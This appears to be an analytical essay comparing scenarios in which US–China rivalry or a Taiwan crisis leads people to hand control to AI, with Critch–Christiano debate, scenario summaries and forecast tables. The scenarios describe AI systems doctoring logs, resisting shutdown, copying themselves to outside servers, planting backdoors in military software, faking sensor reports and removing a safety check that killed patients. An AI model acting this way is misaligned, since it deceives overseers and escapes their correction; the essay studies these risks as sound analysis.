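The main objection to the production web came from Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment. He argued that company owners want dividends, safety and a habitable planet. If each company's AI serves its owners, it will automate everything, produce as much as it can and give the owners the proceeds. When food or oxygen runs short, it will work as hard to secure them as it does to secure electricity for its factories. Christiano could not see at what point the owners lose, unless the AI systems are misaligned in the ordinary sense. In that case, the remedy is to align each system with the people it works for.

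Critch replied by describing a company board with an automated chief executive. At first the board meets regularly with the AI and corrects its course. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without waiting for them. Even if the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, the board tells it to go ahead. Every company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may prevent one.

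He also thinks of alignment as a matter of degree. A system that is 99.99 percent right looks perfect, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, or practically zero. The calculation only applies if the small errors compound and nobody corrects any of them, which is why the abandoned meetings matter so much to his case.

Christiano answered that an AI which keeps the board content from day to day while drifting away from what it really wants is a clear case of misalignment. Critch accepted the term, so their remaining disagreement was narrower: whether competition would make owners knowingly accept such a system. Another commenter suggested that the diagnosis depends on how much work checking takes. On this view, if a small team can realign the AI within a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and the main problem is the pressure that makes even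 two days seem too long. If checking takes as much work as the original training, the technical problem was never solved.

### The savings-rate calculation

Critch's deeper worry was that companies that only accumulate resources will outcompete those that also spend something on human life. Christiano replied with an example in which the average saver reinvests 99 percent of income and one person reinvests 95 percent, spending the rest on living well. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he wrote, that person's share of the world will have fallen by about half.

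The loss is actually smaller than that. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, then while the average fortune grows by a factor of 10,000, this person's grows by

10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900

and the person keeps about 69 percent of the original share. To cut the share in half, the economy would have to grow about 28-million-fold. The correction helps Christiano, whose point was that this kind of competition works very slowly and that a decent life for everyone would cost little in a rich economy.

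But the result depends heavily on the gap between the two saving rates. Christiano mentions that the world currently saves about 25 percent. If a household went on saving 25 percent while automated companies saved everything, its wealth would grow tenfold as the economy grew 10,000-fold, but its share would shrink to a thousandth of what it was, leaving it with almost no influence. It could also struggle to afford land and energy if the companies had bid up their prices.

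The calculation also assumes that the household's property is secure. Christiano noted that taxes usually shift far more wealth from high savers to low savers than this effect shifts in the other direction, and that expropriation in war is much faster still. If competition between AI-run economies did great harm, he expected the cause to be insecure property rights in a race for space, or war between blocs that save at different rates. He therefore considered war a more serious danger than the production web, and thought researchers should pay more attention to treaties that could prevent it.

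Critch answered with a more geopolitical story, in which two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. A group within A starts to care only about efficiency and builds fully automated companies. The change is too subtle to alarm the leaders of either side, but in time it makes A productive enough to threaten B. By then A's leaders can no longer suppress the group, and B allows a similar group to grow to keep up. The two groups have simple aims, so they bargain with each other more easily than their host cultures do, and eventually they take over.

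Christiano asked for an example of this alliance. A US manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that charged for it, so competition would discourage the cooperation that Critch's mechanism requires. Critch replied only in general terms that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, and said he would sort out the confusions in a later post. The half of his answer in which B copies A out of fear is much easier to believe, because it needs no secret cooperation between American and Chinese firms.

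### Would Washington and Beijing let it happen?

Shulman objected that the production web scenario leaves out the governments most able to stop it. In 2021 the US economy was more than $20 trillion and China's was more than $14 trillion. Governments that powerful regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than imminent extinction. If their AI advisers honestly warn them that unregulated automation will kill everybody, including the leaders themselves, they have a strong reason to stop it. There are also few enough of these governments to reach an agreement. He compared their motive to the one that has kept nuclear powers from destroying each other, and thought it much stronger than the motive to limit climate change.

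He allowed for exceptions. AI might let small companies or countries match the great powers in weapons before those powers could act. The United States and China might also wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with loyal AI advisers, although he thought they probably wouldn't.

Critch asked whether American and Chinese cultures would really avoid a race to the bottom. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3 percent chance that a single power or system would take over the world. By 2024 he was much more pessimistic, and wrote of an additional 50 percent chance that after AI reached general human ability, humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to it and die out as a result. These are personal judgements, and the 2024 estimate doesn't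 cover quite the same event as the earlier 10 percent estimate.

Shulman's argument depends on honest warnings reaching people who can act on them. In *AI 2027*, the leaders get a warning, though not from their AI, and carry on anyway.

### Christiano's two stories

Two years before this exchange, Christiano described a slow catastrophe of his own in *What failure looks like* (2019). He started from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Police can try to reduce reported crime or actual crime, and trial and error works much better for the first. In this scenario, institutions become extremely good at hitting their targets as machine learning improves, and a police force eventually does so by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Some states may try to slow this process, but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

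The second half of the story adds AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system does well in training because pleasing its trainers helps it gain influence, and the trainers can't easily distinguish it from a system that simply does its job. These systems make themselves useful for years, until society depends on them so much that it could not recover if many of them failed together.

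That failure would probably come at a moment of weakness, and Christiano's first example of one is a conflict between states. The shock of the conflict puts some automated systems in conditions unlike any they met in training, and they fail. Their failures add to the disruption, which causes more systems to fail, and frightened people make things worse. The influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to behave well, since their aim is now to hold power after the crisis. People rebuild after an ordinary war, but after this one they would have to live alongside powerful AI systems that they could not get rid of.

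In this account, the crisis comes after companies and governments have spent many years delegating most of their work to AI for ordinary reasons. People lose control of that work during the war. A clash between the United States and China could therefore be decisive even if no leader gave an AI new authority while it lasted. Christiano also describes a quieter route, in which military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

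In April 2021, a week after Critch's post, Christiano published a second story, in which rivalry with China plays a larger part. An investment boom has filled the United States with factories that AI systems design and run. The American defence establishment no longer has any idea what a war would look like. Its top priority is to keep the boom going as fast as China's, because falling even a few years behind might make the United States irrelevant.

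People can no longer follow what the machines do, so they judge the machines by results. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city and then fake the messages coming out of it so that everything looks fine. Engineers respond by adding satellites and other sensors, and they train the AI to avoid anything that people would later recognise as a fraud. These fixes work, but each adds another layer that only machines understand. For a while people can still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, as its own AI forecasts predict. There are treaties between countries, but nobody can say exactly what effect they have.

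Eventually machines corrupt the sensors, so the reports still look perfect while the people who might have intervened are dead or powerless. The story includes no war. Christiano explained in the comments that he was mostly extrapolating from the recent peace between great powers, and that a war might come before the boom. He didn't think the story was especially likely. He had made alignment somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

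In this story, mutual fear keeps people from reversing the handover to AI, even without a crisis. In an interview with the podcast AXRP the same year, Christiano described how the handover becomes permanent. Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no one else to do it, and the AI workforce is strong enough to stop them from taking it back.

### Gradual disempowerment

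*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the most developed account of this kind, argues that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI improved slowly and no system sought influence or plotted against them.

They start by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people at all. They attribute this partly to voting and consumer choice, but more to the fact that these institutions can't run without human labour. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a totalitarian one needs people to staff its secret police, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. States that depend less on their citizens tend to listen to them less, as in countries that live on oil revenue. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed its streets with machines would be in a similar position, and its citizens would also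 have lost the threat of revolt.

The first pressure that Kulveit and colleagues expect to push governments towards handing power to AI is competition between states. A country that relies on people for its defence, economic planning and regulation may lose ground to one that gives AI more power, and moving first brings particular advantages in military affairs and diplomacy. The other pressures are domestic. AI is cheaper and faster than a civil service, and it doesn't build its own power base or refuse orders on principle, at least while it stays under control. These pressures exist without a crisis, although a government facing one would presumably feel the competition with other states more strongly.

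Elections could continue throughout, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means, and oversight boards would use more AI to review decisions. In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people live well but have little say in decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they can't secure their basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because the state treats them as a nuisance.

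Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to rescue a failing one often just moves the problem. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If only some countries limit AI, the strongest economies may belong to the states whose people have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination, but admit that nobody has a concrete plan that looks likely to work.

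The most serious objection is one that Christiano and Shulman had already made to Critch. If people have AI systems that are honest and on their side, those systems will warn them that they are losing influence and help them organise against it. A slow process leaves plenty of time for this. Kulveit and colleagues insist that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, but their possible remedies include AI delegates that argue faithfully for people's interests, which concedes part of the objection.

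The strength of the objection depends on whom the AI serves. Christiano's saver can live off capital indefinitely only if a state keeps enforcing the saver's property rights. A citizen with no capital has a vote and the bargaining power that comes from being needed. If that citizen were no longer needed, a perfectly loyal AI adviser could explain exactly what was happening but would have nothing to bargain with, while the government's equally loyal AI helped the government stay in power. Alignment would prevent AI systems from deceiving the people they work for, but it would not determine how those people treat everyone else, or whether two governments that fear each other can agree to slow down.

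Another criticism, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that Kulveit and colleagues' account and a similar one by Kasirzadeh both assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. In Kasirzadeh's account, small harms weaken society until some triggering event brings it down. A US–China conflict could be that event, but it could also interrupt AI's progress by cutting off the supply of chips on which it depends.

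## Scenarios in which a crisis or war breaks out

Some stories include an open confrontation between great powers, but they differ on what it would lead to. In one, frightened governments give control of their missiles to an AI that is trying to start a world war. In another, China invades Taiwan, and the resulting chip shortage slows AI so much that leaders do not hand over power.

### A leaked AI looks for a war

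*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is the most detailed of these stories. Steven Veld wrote it with AI Futures Project as a variation on *AI 2027* in which OpenBrain is only a month ahead of two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and Agent-4 resists its shutdown. Veld also made alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent, and gave AI persuasion a larger role.

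Competition for customers leads companies to release powerful models early. A NeuroMorph model updates the software that dispenses medicine in a network of hospitals. It removes a safety check to make the software faster, although it knows that patients could get an overdose. Four people in intensive care die. Protests break out in several states, and Congress requires the companies to give the Department of Energy their best models for testing. As a result, when a memo about Agent-4's deceptions leaks in October 2027, officials are more ready to act than in *AI 2027*.

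The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 is aligned and becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has already doctored its logs, and it points out everything suspicious in Elara-3's record. After a week and hundreds of tests, the human experts conclude only that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. On that basis, the President orders every copy of Agent-4 at OpenBrain shut down, even though this could make the United States lose the race.

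By then Agent-4 has a copy in China. It helped to run OpenBrain's security, and it let Chinese hackers steal it because theft offered more than escape would: plenty of compute, an alibi and a possible ally. At DeepCent it joins forces with Deep-1, the leading Chinese model, which is also misaligned. Deep-1 becomes far more capable with Agent-4's help, and DeepCent renames it Deep-2. The Chinese worry about sabotage and freeze Agent-4 too, but it has already copied itself to cryptocurrency farms and small cloud providers around the world.

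Both superpowers have now switched Agent-4 off, so it turns to other countries. On 5 November it posts its weights across the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and that within a year the Americans will have a superintelligence that nobody can resist. It says that a country running Agent-4 could keep pace, and could shut it down at any time. Agent-4 concedes that they have reason not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust Washington even less.

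Washington threatens any country that hosts Agent-4 with trade restrictions and the expulsion of its diplomats. It also offers to share 15 percent of America's AI compute among countries that let American inspectors search their data centres for Agent-4, and to give its closest allies a limited vote on the most important decisions about American AI. The allies accept quickly. More than a dozen countries refuse, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, because using AI on American servers would still leave them dependent on the United States.

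These governments start cautiously and give Agent-4 only low-stakes tasks. Agent-4 then creates emergencies that make them want more help. It assists hackers, terrorists and crime syndicates, while crime falls sharply in countries that let it into their policing and cyber defence. Agent-4 and Deep-2 also spread anti-American messages through tens of thousands of fake accounts. Some countries threaten to bomb American data centres, and war looks almost certain. Many governments now put Agent-4 in charge of targeting for their drone swarms and cruise missiles. Where they don't, it hides backdoors in their military software. Deep-2 has meanwhile gained control of much of China's military technology, but neither AI has got into any country's nuclear command system.

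Agent-4 needs some authority to provoke a crisis, which then leads governments to give it more. Veld explains persuasively that countries with no other advanced model give in because they lose more by refusing, whereas the United States and China can fall back on other models if they shut Agent-4 down. The pace is harder to believe, because in less than a month cautious governments go from trying Agent-4 on minor tasks to letting it aim missiles, even though American experts have publicly judged it to be probably misaligned. Backdoors would let the AI take control of some of the same weapons without anyone's consent, so the plot doesn't depend entirely on governments handing them over.

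### How the war fails to happen

Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have a 10 percent chance of taking over the world, and much of that chance depends on getting people to fight each other. They decide to act now because waiting would worsen their position: the United States has far more compute, and Elara-3 will soon surpass them both.

On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm strikes a large Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Iran calls this self-defence against the American "intelligence explosion" and promises more attacks until it stops. Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The Americans have just regained a narrow lead, and their leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 persuades them not to. It argues that such threats might normally be safe to dismiss, but that these come largely from two AIs that don't fear retaliation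 the way human leaders do. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and goes no further.

In Veld's scenario, American restraint prevents the world war the AIs want, but an AI suggested that restraint. The President in *AI 2027* also relies on a brilliant and convincing AI adviser, which is working against him. Veld's President has a better adviser, but his only evidence of this is an inconclusive set of test results.

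Once escalation looks unlikely, Agent-4 and Deep-2 contact Elara-3 and propose a settlement. People keep the Earth, Deep-2 gets half of the rest of the universe and Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. In public, governments sign an AI arms control treaty, and a new AI, Consensus-1, will enforce both the treaty and the secret division of space. For the first few months the signatories enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90 percent of the world's AI compute, which throws the economy into disarray. Data centres then gradually come back online, as auditors get devices that check what the servers are doing and factories start making chips that can run only Consensus-1. Elara-3 reports all of this to the White House, while the other two AIs tell their host governments only about the treaty.

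The terms are very favourable to the side that expected to lose, which had a 10 percent chance of winning everything and is now guaranteed three quarters of space. Veld acknowledges that the two AIs ask for more than their strength justifies, and says that Elara-3 agrees because it hates the deaths a war would cause and is as averse to risk as the people it represents. The trade is reasonable for someone who cares mainly about surviving on Earth.

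This scenario still involves a handover of a kind. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and most of the leaders who agreed to it misunderstand its purpose. In later decades, Elara-3 helps to overthrow the Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian governments, which discover too late that their own AIs have betrayed them.

Kokotajlo says that so much upheaval in a few months, followed by a grand treaty, seems "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". But he takes the scenario seriously because similar things happen quite often in his group's tabletop exercises. He can also imagine the United States racing on and winning everything, or a third world war. The exercises are modest evidence, since players can agree in an afternoon on a treaty that might take governments years.

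Veld says that the treaty could plausibly have collapsed into world war, and that he wrote an ending in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. He tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations, but both ran into problems. He can't tell whether those problems reflect the world or his own imagination, because he had borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. One reader doubted the beginning of the scenario, arguing that the public would forget four hospital deaths within days and that it might take 10,000 deaths to change policy. If that reader is right, the President might never have shut Agent-4 down at OpenBrain.

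### Three crises over Taiwan

Taiwan, with its chip factories, is the obvious place for a direct clash between the United States and China. Three stories start with an invasion or blockade of the island and end very differently.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the think tank CFG, sets out five scenarios, including one called "Arms Race". In that scenario, the American president starts a secret AI project in 2026, which only 200 trusted people know about. China finds out almost at once, merges its AI companies into a consortium and steals the leading American models in 2027. It doesn't put the stolen models into its weapons because it worries about poisoned data, so it uses them to train its own models faster.

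Both militaries automate before any fighting starts. By early 2028 AI can manage logistics, plan routes and predict troop movements in seconds, and in war games commanders approve simulations instead of planning operations. An American cyberattack then cuts off much of the power to China's main AI site. The Chinese president fears that a superhuman AI could soon let the United States shoot down China's missiles or disable them before launch. In July 2028 he publicly offers a pause in military AI and links it to what China will do about Taiwan. Washington refuses because neither side could check that the other was complying.

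In the ending called "Hot War", Chinese troops land on Taiwan a month later. Retaliatory strikes go out within seconds, with almost no human oversight. Drone swarms sink aircraft carriers within hours, and explosions destroy Taiwan's leading chip factories. AI systems recommend both escalation and de-escalation, and military leaders increasingly defer to them. When the war turns against China, its president orders strikes on American data centres to cripple the AI behind the American campaign. The scenario ends with the United States hitting data centres in China and warning that it will treat any further attack on its own as a nuclear first strike.

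This ending comes close to a military handover, though the two presidents still make the gravest decisions, and humans decide on both the strike on American data centres and the nuclear warning. The AIs have no hidden aims in this story. Officers are sidelined only because decisions must be made quickly, and most of the delegation had already happened in peacetime because each side expected the other to delegate too.

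The other ending starts from the same refusal, but China blockades Taiwan instead of invading, and the resulting nuclear crisis reduces the authority of AI. The United States issues a 72-hour ultimatum, China threatens to use nuclear weapons, and the American president backs down and offers concessions. Both countries pause some of their military AI programmes, and foreign auditors move into data centres and chip factories. Neither side trusts the arrangement and flare-ups continue, but each one leads both governments to give the auditors more power. Restrictions also spread to commercial AI, at great economic cost.

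*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, by *AI 2027* co-author Romeo Dean, sets its crisis much later. Dean wrote it over three Sundays and calls it not very well researched. The story branches by speed of takeoff, and the Taiwan crisis occurs in the slow branch. In late 2033 the two governments agree not to use military AI without a human in the loop. Both cheat, and both know from their spies that the other is cheating. China pulls ahead because robots build its chip factories. The computing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, costs a Chinese company $500 and an American one $2,500.

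The Americans see that they are losing and begin to sabotage Chinese AI companies with less concern about getting caught. China discovers this in late 2034, blockades Taiwan and retaliates through its own spies. The United States has moved much of its chip production home by then, but the blockade still cuts its supply of new AI chips by 40 percent. By June 2035 China has a superintelligence, despite attacks on its data centres by drones and robots the Americans smuggled in. Chinese leaders want to strengthen the country before the conflict gets worse, so they give the AI control of nearly a billion robots. China's robots, drones and computing power then double every month. Once China has air defences that can stop nuclear missiles, the United States surrenders.

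This is the clearest case among these stories of a crisis causing a handover, because leaders who fear an attack give an AI control of their industry and defence in one decision. Chinese researchers have had years to work on alignment, and the AI is loyal. It later proposes a future in keeping with its creators' values, in which China takes most of the galaxies. In the fast branch, an American company loses control of its AI without any war. Dean explains that he doesn't think China is inherently better at keeping control, but that a slow takeoff gives China time to use its factories and researchers time to solve alignment. Kokotajlo thought this ending plausible and perhaps the most likely, but was "quite worried about much worse outcomes".

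One reader objected that the United States surrenders too easily in this scenario. A country with a weaker but still superhuman AI could develop cheap and terrible weapons, such as targeted diseases, or hide a nuclear bomb in a shipping container, and missile defences wouldn't stop either. The reader cited 1994, when the United States didn't attack North Korea's nuclear facilities because North Korean artillery could have destroyed Seoul, and argued that the likely result is a stand-off between two AI powers. A stand-off wouldn't necessarily prevent the handover, because China's leaders had already given the AI its robots before the Americans surrendered, and it might even give American leaders a reason to do the same.

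*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* puts China's invasion of Taiwan in late 2026, when AI is much weaker. It takes most of its technical assumptions from *AI 2027* but changes the politics. A trade war has caused a depression and largely cut the US off from Taiwanese chips, so the US has little interest in defending Taiwan. The invasion mostly succeeds, but engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their factory to keep China from using it. The US and China both rush to build replacements, which will take more than four years.

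Meanwhile, the American president limits the share of chips that OpenBrain can keep. China pools its chips and trains a model that can do research about as well as a talented human. Officials hope that thousands of copies will amount to a nation of researchers, but the copies think too much alike and only triple the pace of research. By the end of 2027 progress has almost stopped, and campaigners hope for a treaty before the new factories open. The word "optimistic" is in quotation marks for good reason, since the delay comes with a depression and the conquest of Taiwan.

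Timing explains much of the difference between these results. The 2026 invasion comes before AI is good enough to take over anything important, so its main effect is to destroy chips. By 2028 leaders can rely on automated command systems, and by 2035 a superintelligence can run a whole economy. A crisis can lead to a handover only if an AI is capable of taking charge, and the later the crisis comes, the more control leaders can hand over. The blockade in "Arms Race" shows that they may still choose not to.

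### Wars that start with the machines

Delegation to AI can also come before the fighting and cause it. Kalra and Boudreaux (2025) describe an AI that misreads Chinese manoeuvres. Like Critch's flash war, this scenario requires only that the AI make a mistake, not that it scheme. In another of their scenarios, American utilities give AI systems control of the electricity grid, and the systems pursue the wrong goal and cause widespread blackouts.

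War is a minor theme in this literature. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 12 loss-of-control scenarios with outcomes definite enough to put a price on. Only one ended in large-scale war, while four ended in extinction. They classify disasters short of extinction as only "bounded" loss of control. A war that begins with an AI's mistake could therefore be terrible without leading to AI taking power.

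In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from Marine Corps University, the handover itself triggers the war. On 27 May 2030 an American AI takes full control of the country's defences. Within 12 hours its Chinese counterpart concludes that the threat is close to certain and attacks. The two AIs destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology. They don't harm people directly, but humanity is left with seventeenth-century technology overnight. The AIs in Veld's scenario strike a bargain, and this very brief story doesn't explain why an AI clever enough to run a country's defences would choose mutual ruin instead. It does identify a danger that the longer stories mostly pass over, which is that a rival may see the handover as a reason to strike before the new system is ready.

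### Plan A: the two governments agree to wait

In July 2026 AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China avoid the race and together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course and considers it plausible enough to aim for.

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* compares Plan A, in which the United States and China coordinate to slow AI down, with three alternatives. Under Plan B, the United States holds China back by hostile means so that it can slow down without losing its lead. Plan C leaves the decision to the leading company, which is willing to give up its lead for safety, but nothing more. Under Plan D, the companies won't slow down at all. The sabotage that leads to the blockade in Dean's story is typical of Plan B, so one argument for Plan A is that the next best option could start a war.

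Some readers thought Plan A too optimistic about what the agreement could control. In the scenario, the world keeps adding computing power while governments hold back better algorithms. One commenter argued that researchers will probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, after which limits on large data centres would achieve little. The commenter wanted strict limits on who may learn about advanced AI research, and wanted the US and China to station officials permanently in each other's laboratories. A reader who had worked on the project preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, and guessed that this alone would often gain 15 to 30 years.

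Defenders of Plan A replied that it includes serious measures to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out a flaw in the proposal for mutual inspection of laboratories. If inspectors from both countries learned of a very efficient algorithm, each government could run it without the other knowing. The original objection is still a serious one, because Plan A would have the world build a great many chips, and the more chips there are, the more an unexpected algorithm could do with them.

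The two governments might also not sign such an agreement, or might not keep it. Lifland and his colleagues could not write a believable ending of this kind for *AI 2027*. In both *AI 2027* and "Arms Race", the American president turns down a Chinese offer. In Dean's story, the two sides sign an agreement and then cheat.

In another of CFG's scenarios, the US and China reach an agreement that later breaks down. An AI called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mainly from phishing and stolen cryptocurrency. The sum is trivial, but the incident frightens governments into setting up a hotline between the two presidents, and in 2029 the two countries agree not to release more capable models to the public. In the darker of Özcan and colleagues' two endings, the agreement lasts about two and a half years. A company's chief executive then tells a new American president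 that the country's scientific lead is at stake, and the President permits a twelve-month "controlled pilot". Beijing does the same within days, and generals on both sides treat the pilots as a sprint.

In the better ending, the agreement survives because researchers use the time it gives them to learn how to detect when an AI is deceiving them, and a much broader treaty follows. The comparison also suggests that the kind of crisis matters, because a scare caused by an AI gives both governments the same problem, while a conflict over Taiwan gives them reason to fear each other.

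| Scenario | Trigger | Crisis and handover | Speed | Who hands over | Misaligned AI needed? | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | US–China race | Rivalry causes the handover; the AIs then stir up a war scare | Months to lose control, under three years more to the end | OpenBrain, then both governments | Yes | AI kills almost everyone |
| Production web | Commercial competition | No crisis | Years; little more than one in the fastest version | Companies | Disputed | Machines use up what people need to live |
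| Flash war | False alarm | Delegation causes the war | Too fast for people to intervene | Two countries' armed forces | No | Everyone dies |
| Veld | Agent-4 leaks itself | Each feeds the other | About a month from leak to drone strike | More than a dozen governments outside the American alliance | Yes | Treaty; misaligned AIs get three quarters of space |
| Özcan and colleagues, "Hot War" | Refused pause, then invasion of Taiwan | Delegation comes first; war deepens it | Years of automation, then strikes within seconds | Both armed forces, in part | No | Brink of nuclear war |
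| Özcan and colleagues, blockade | Refused pause, then blockade of Taiwan | Crisis restrains AI | A stand-off, then years of truce | Nobody | No | Uneasy balance between three blocs |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, slow branch | American sabotage, then blockade of Taiwan | Crisis causes the handover | About a year | China's leaders | No | US surrenders; the AI stays loyal to China |
| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | Invasion of Taiwan | Crisis delays AI | Progress stalls within about a year | Nobody | No | Chip shortage and hope of a treaty |
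| *Strong Artificial Intelligence* | US gives its defences to an AI | Handover causes the war | Hours | United States | No | Both AIs and modern technology destroyed |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Both governments act to slow AI | Agreement replaces the race | Ten-year delay | Nobody is rushed into it | No, but the risk of it is a reason to wait | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 |

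## Whether a US–China crisis would come first, and whether it would speed AI up

In the three Taiwan stories, China makes its move in late 2026, August 2028 and late 2034. The first date has almost passed without an invasion, but the second fits the current view in Washington fairly well. *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report of 1 October in The Straits Times, says American officials think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, although Xi Jinping told his armed forces to be ready by 2027. Purges have reduced China's military commission from seven members to two active ones, including Xi, and Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. One official said "I think 2028 becomes pretty sporty" if the ruling party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth term in a row.

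The first step in these scenarios requires a crisis that comes when AI is already good enough for leaders to rely on and that doesn't do too much damage to the industry that builds AI.

### Taiwan forecasts and AI forecasts

Forecasts about Taiwan differ widely, partly because forecasters have answered different questions. On the prediction site Metaculus, 886 people have answered *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022), and a smaller group has answered a question about a blockade. The blog post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites higher odds of invasion from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, though the blogger thought the 2027 figure was a bit high and bet against it.

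Some forecasts include lesser clashes. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2027, will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic* (2026) concerns the Pratas Islands, a small Taiwanese outpost in the South China Sea. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* covers any attack on or blockade of Taiwan's main island within six months. Two American think tanks have also polled experts. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked about crises in 2026, and the Atlantic Council asked about the next ten years for *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026).

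| Question | Source | Date of forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by 2028? | casens, Metaculus | November 2025 | 10% |
| Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan before 2030, or before 2035? | Metaculus, 90 forecasters | November 2025 | 40%, 70% |
| Will China invade Taiwan by the end of 2027, or before 2030? | Manifold, in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* | Undated | About 22%, 37% |
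| Will China's military invade, blockade or attack the main island in the next six months? | RAND Forecasting Initiative | November 2025 | 1% |
| Will Taiwan publicly accuse China of landing military personnel on the Pratas Islands without authorization before 1 January 2027? | Good Judgment Open | Early 2026 | 23% |
| Will there be a crisis between China and Taiwan in 2026? | CFR | November 2025 | 50% or higher |
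| Will China try to take Taiwan by force within ten years? | Aylward and colleagues | November–December 2025 | 70% of 447 experts think so |

The last two rows are less alarming than they look. The 70 percent is the share of experts who thought an attack more likely than not, and many of them may have thought it only slightly more likely. CFR's experts put 28 of the 30 conflicts on their list at 50 percent or higher, so that rating does little to distinguish Taiwan from the others.

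Specialists also disagree about the purges. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart et al., 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 79 former American officials and China experts. Only 13 percent thought the purges would stop China from using significant force in the next two years. Forty-one percent thought a US–China conflict over Taiwan within three years was more likely than it had been a year earlier, and 24 percent thought it was less likely. The officials who spoke to Reuters had ten more months of evidence, including a year in which Chinese exercises only partly recovered from a weak 2025. But some of President Trump's advisers left a May 2026 summit with Xi fearing that China would move against Taiwan within five years, according to an Axios story described in *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?* (Kapper, 2026). The two views are compatible if the danger lies between 2028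 and 2031.

The AI forecasts cover much the same years. AI Futures Project's August 2026 update projects automated coding for mid-2027 to early 2028, and Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything is 2030. Fifty-eight percent of the Atlantic Council's experts expect AI to match people at any cognitive task by 2036. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but such estimates have since quickly moved earlier. None of these forecasts covers military command, and generals might let an AI run a campaign either well after it becomes able to or before it is ready.

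The blockade forecasts allow a rough estimate of how likely a crisis is to coincide with takeoff. They imply a chance of about one in eight each year, both before and after 2030. If takeoff lasts two years, as in Lifland's median forecast, the chance that a blockade begins during it is

1 − 0.875² ≈ 0.23

The same calculation gives 0.74 for a ten-year takeoff. The estimate depends on the year-old opinions of 90 people, and it assumes that AI itself doesn't make a crisis more likely.

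*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that war could come years before either government takes advanced AI seriously. It adds that forecasters who leave this possibility out of their AI timelines should say so. The argument weakened in 2026, when AI Futures Project moved its coding forecasts earlier and American officials came to expect an invasion later. If a crisis came in 2028 or afterwards, both governments would probably already be using AI to do much of their technical work.

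### Crises that don't need AI

China has reasons to move against Taiwan that have nothing to do with AI. Its leaders may see the next few years as their best chance before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country. Xi, who is in his seventies, may also want to settle Taiwan's status in his lifetime.

A war elsewhere could also draw the two powers in. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post, imagines the wars over Ukraine and Iran merging with one over Taiwan, because a long war with Iran would tie down American forces and give China an opening. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, analyse such routes more systematically. They write the chance that a smaller conflict grows into a great-power war as a product:

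conflict rate × great-power involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation)

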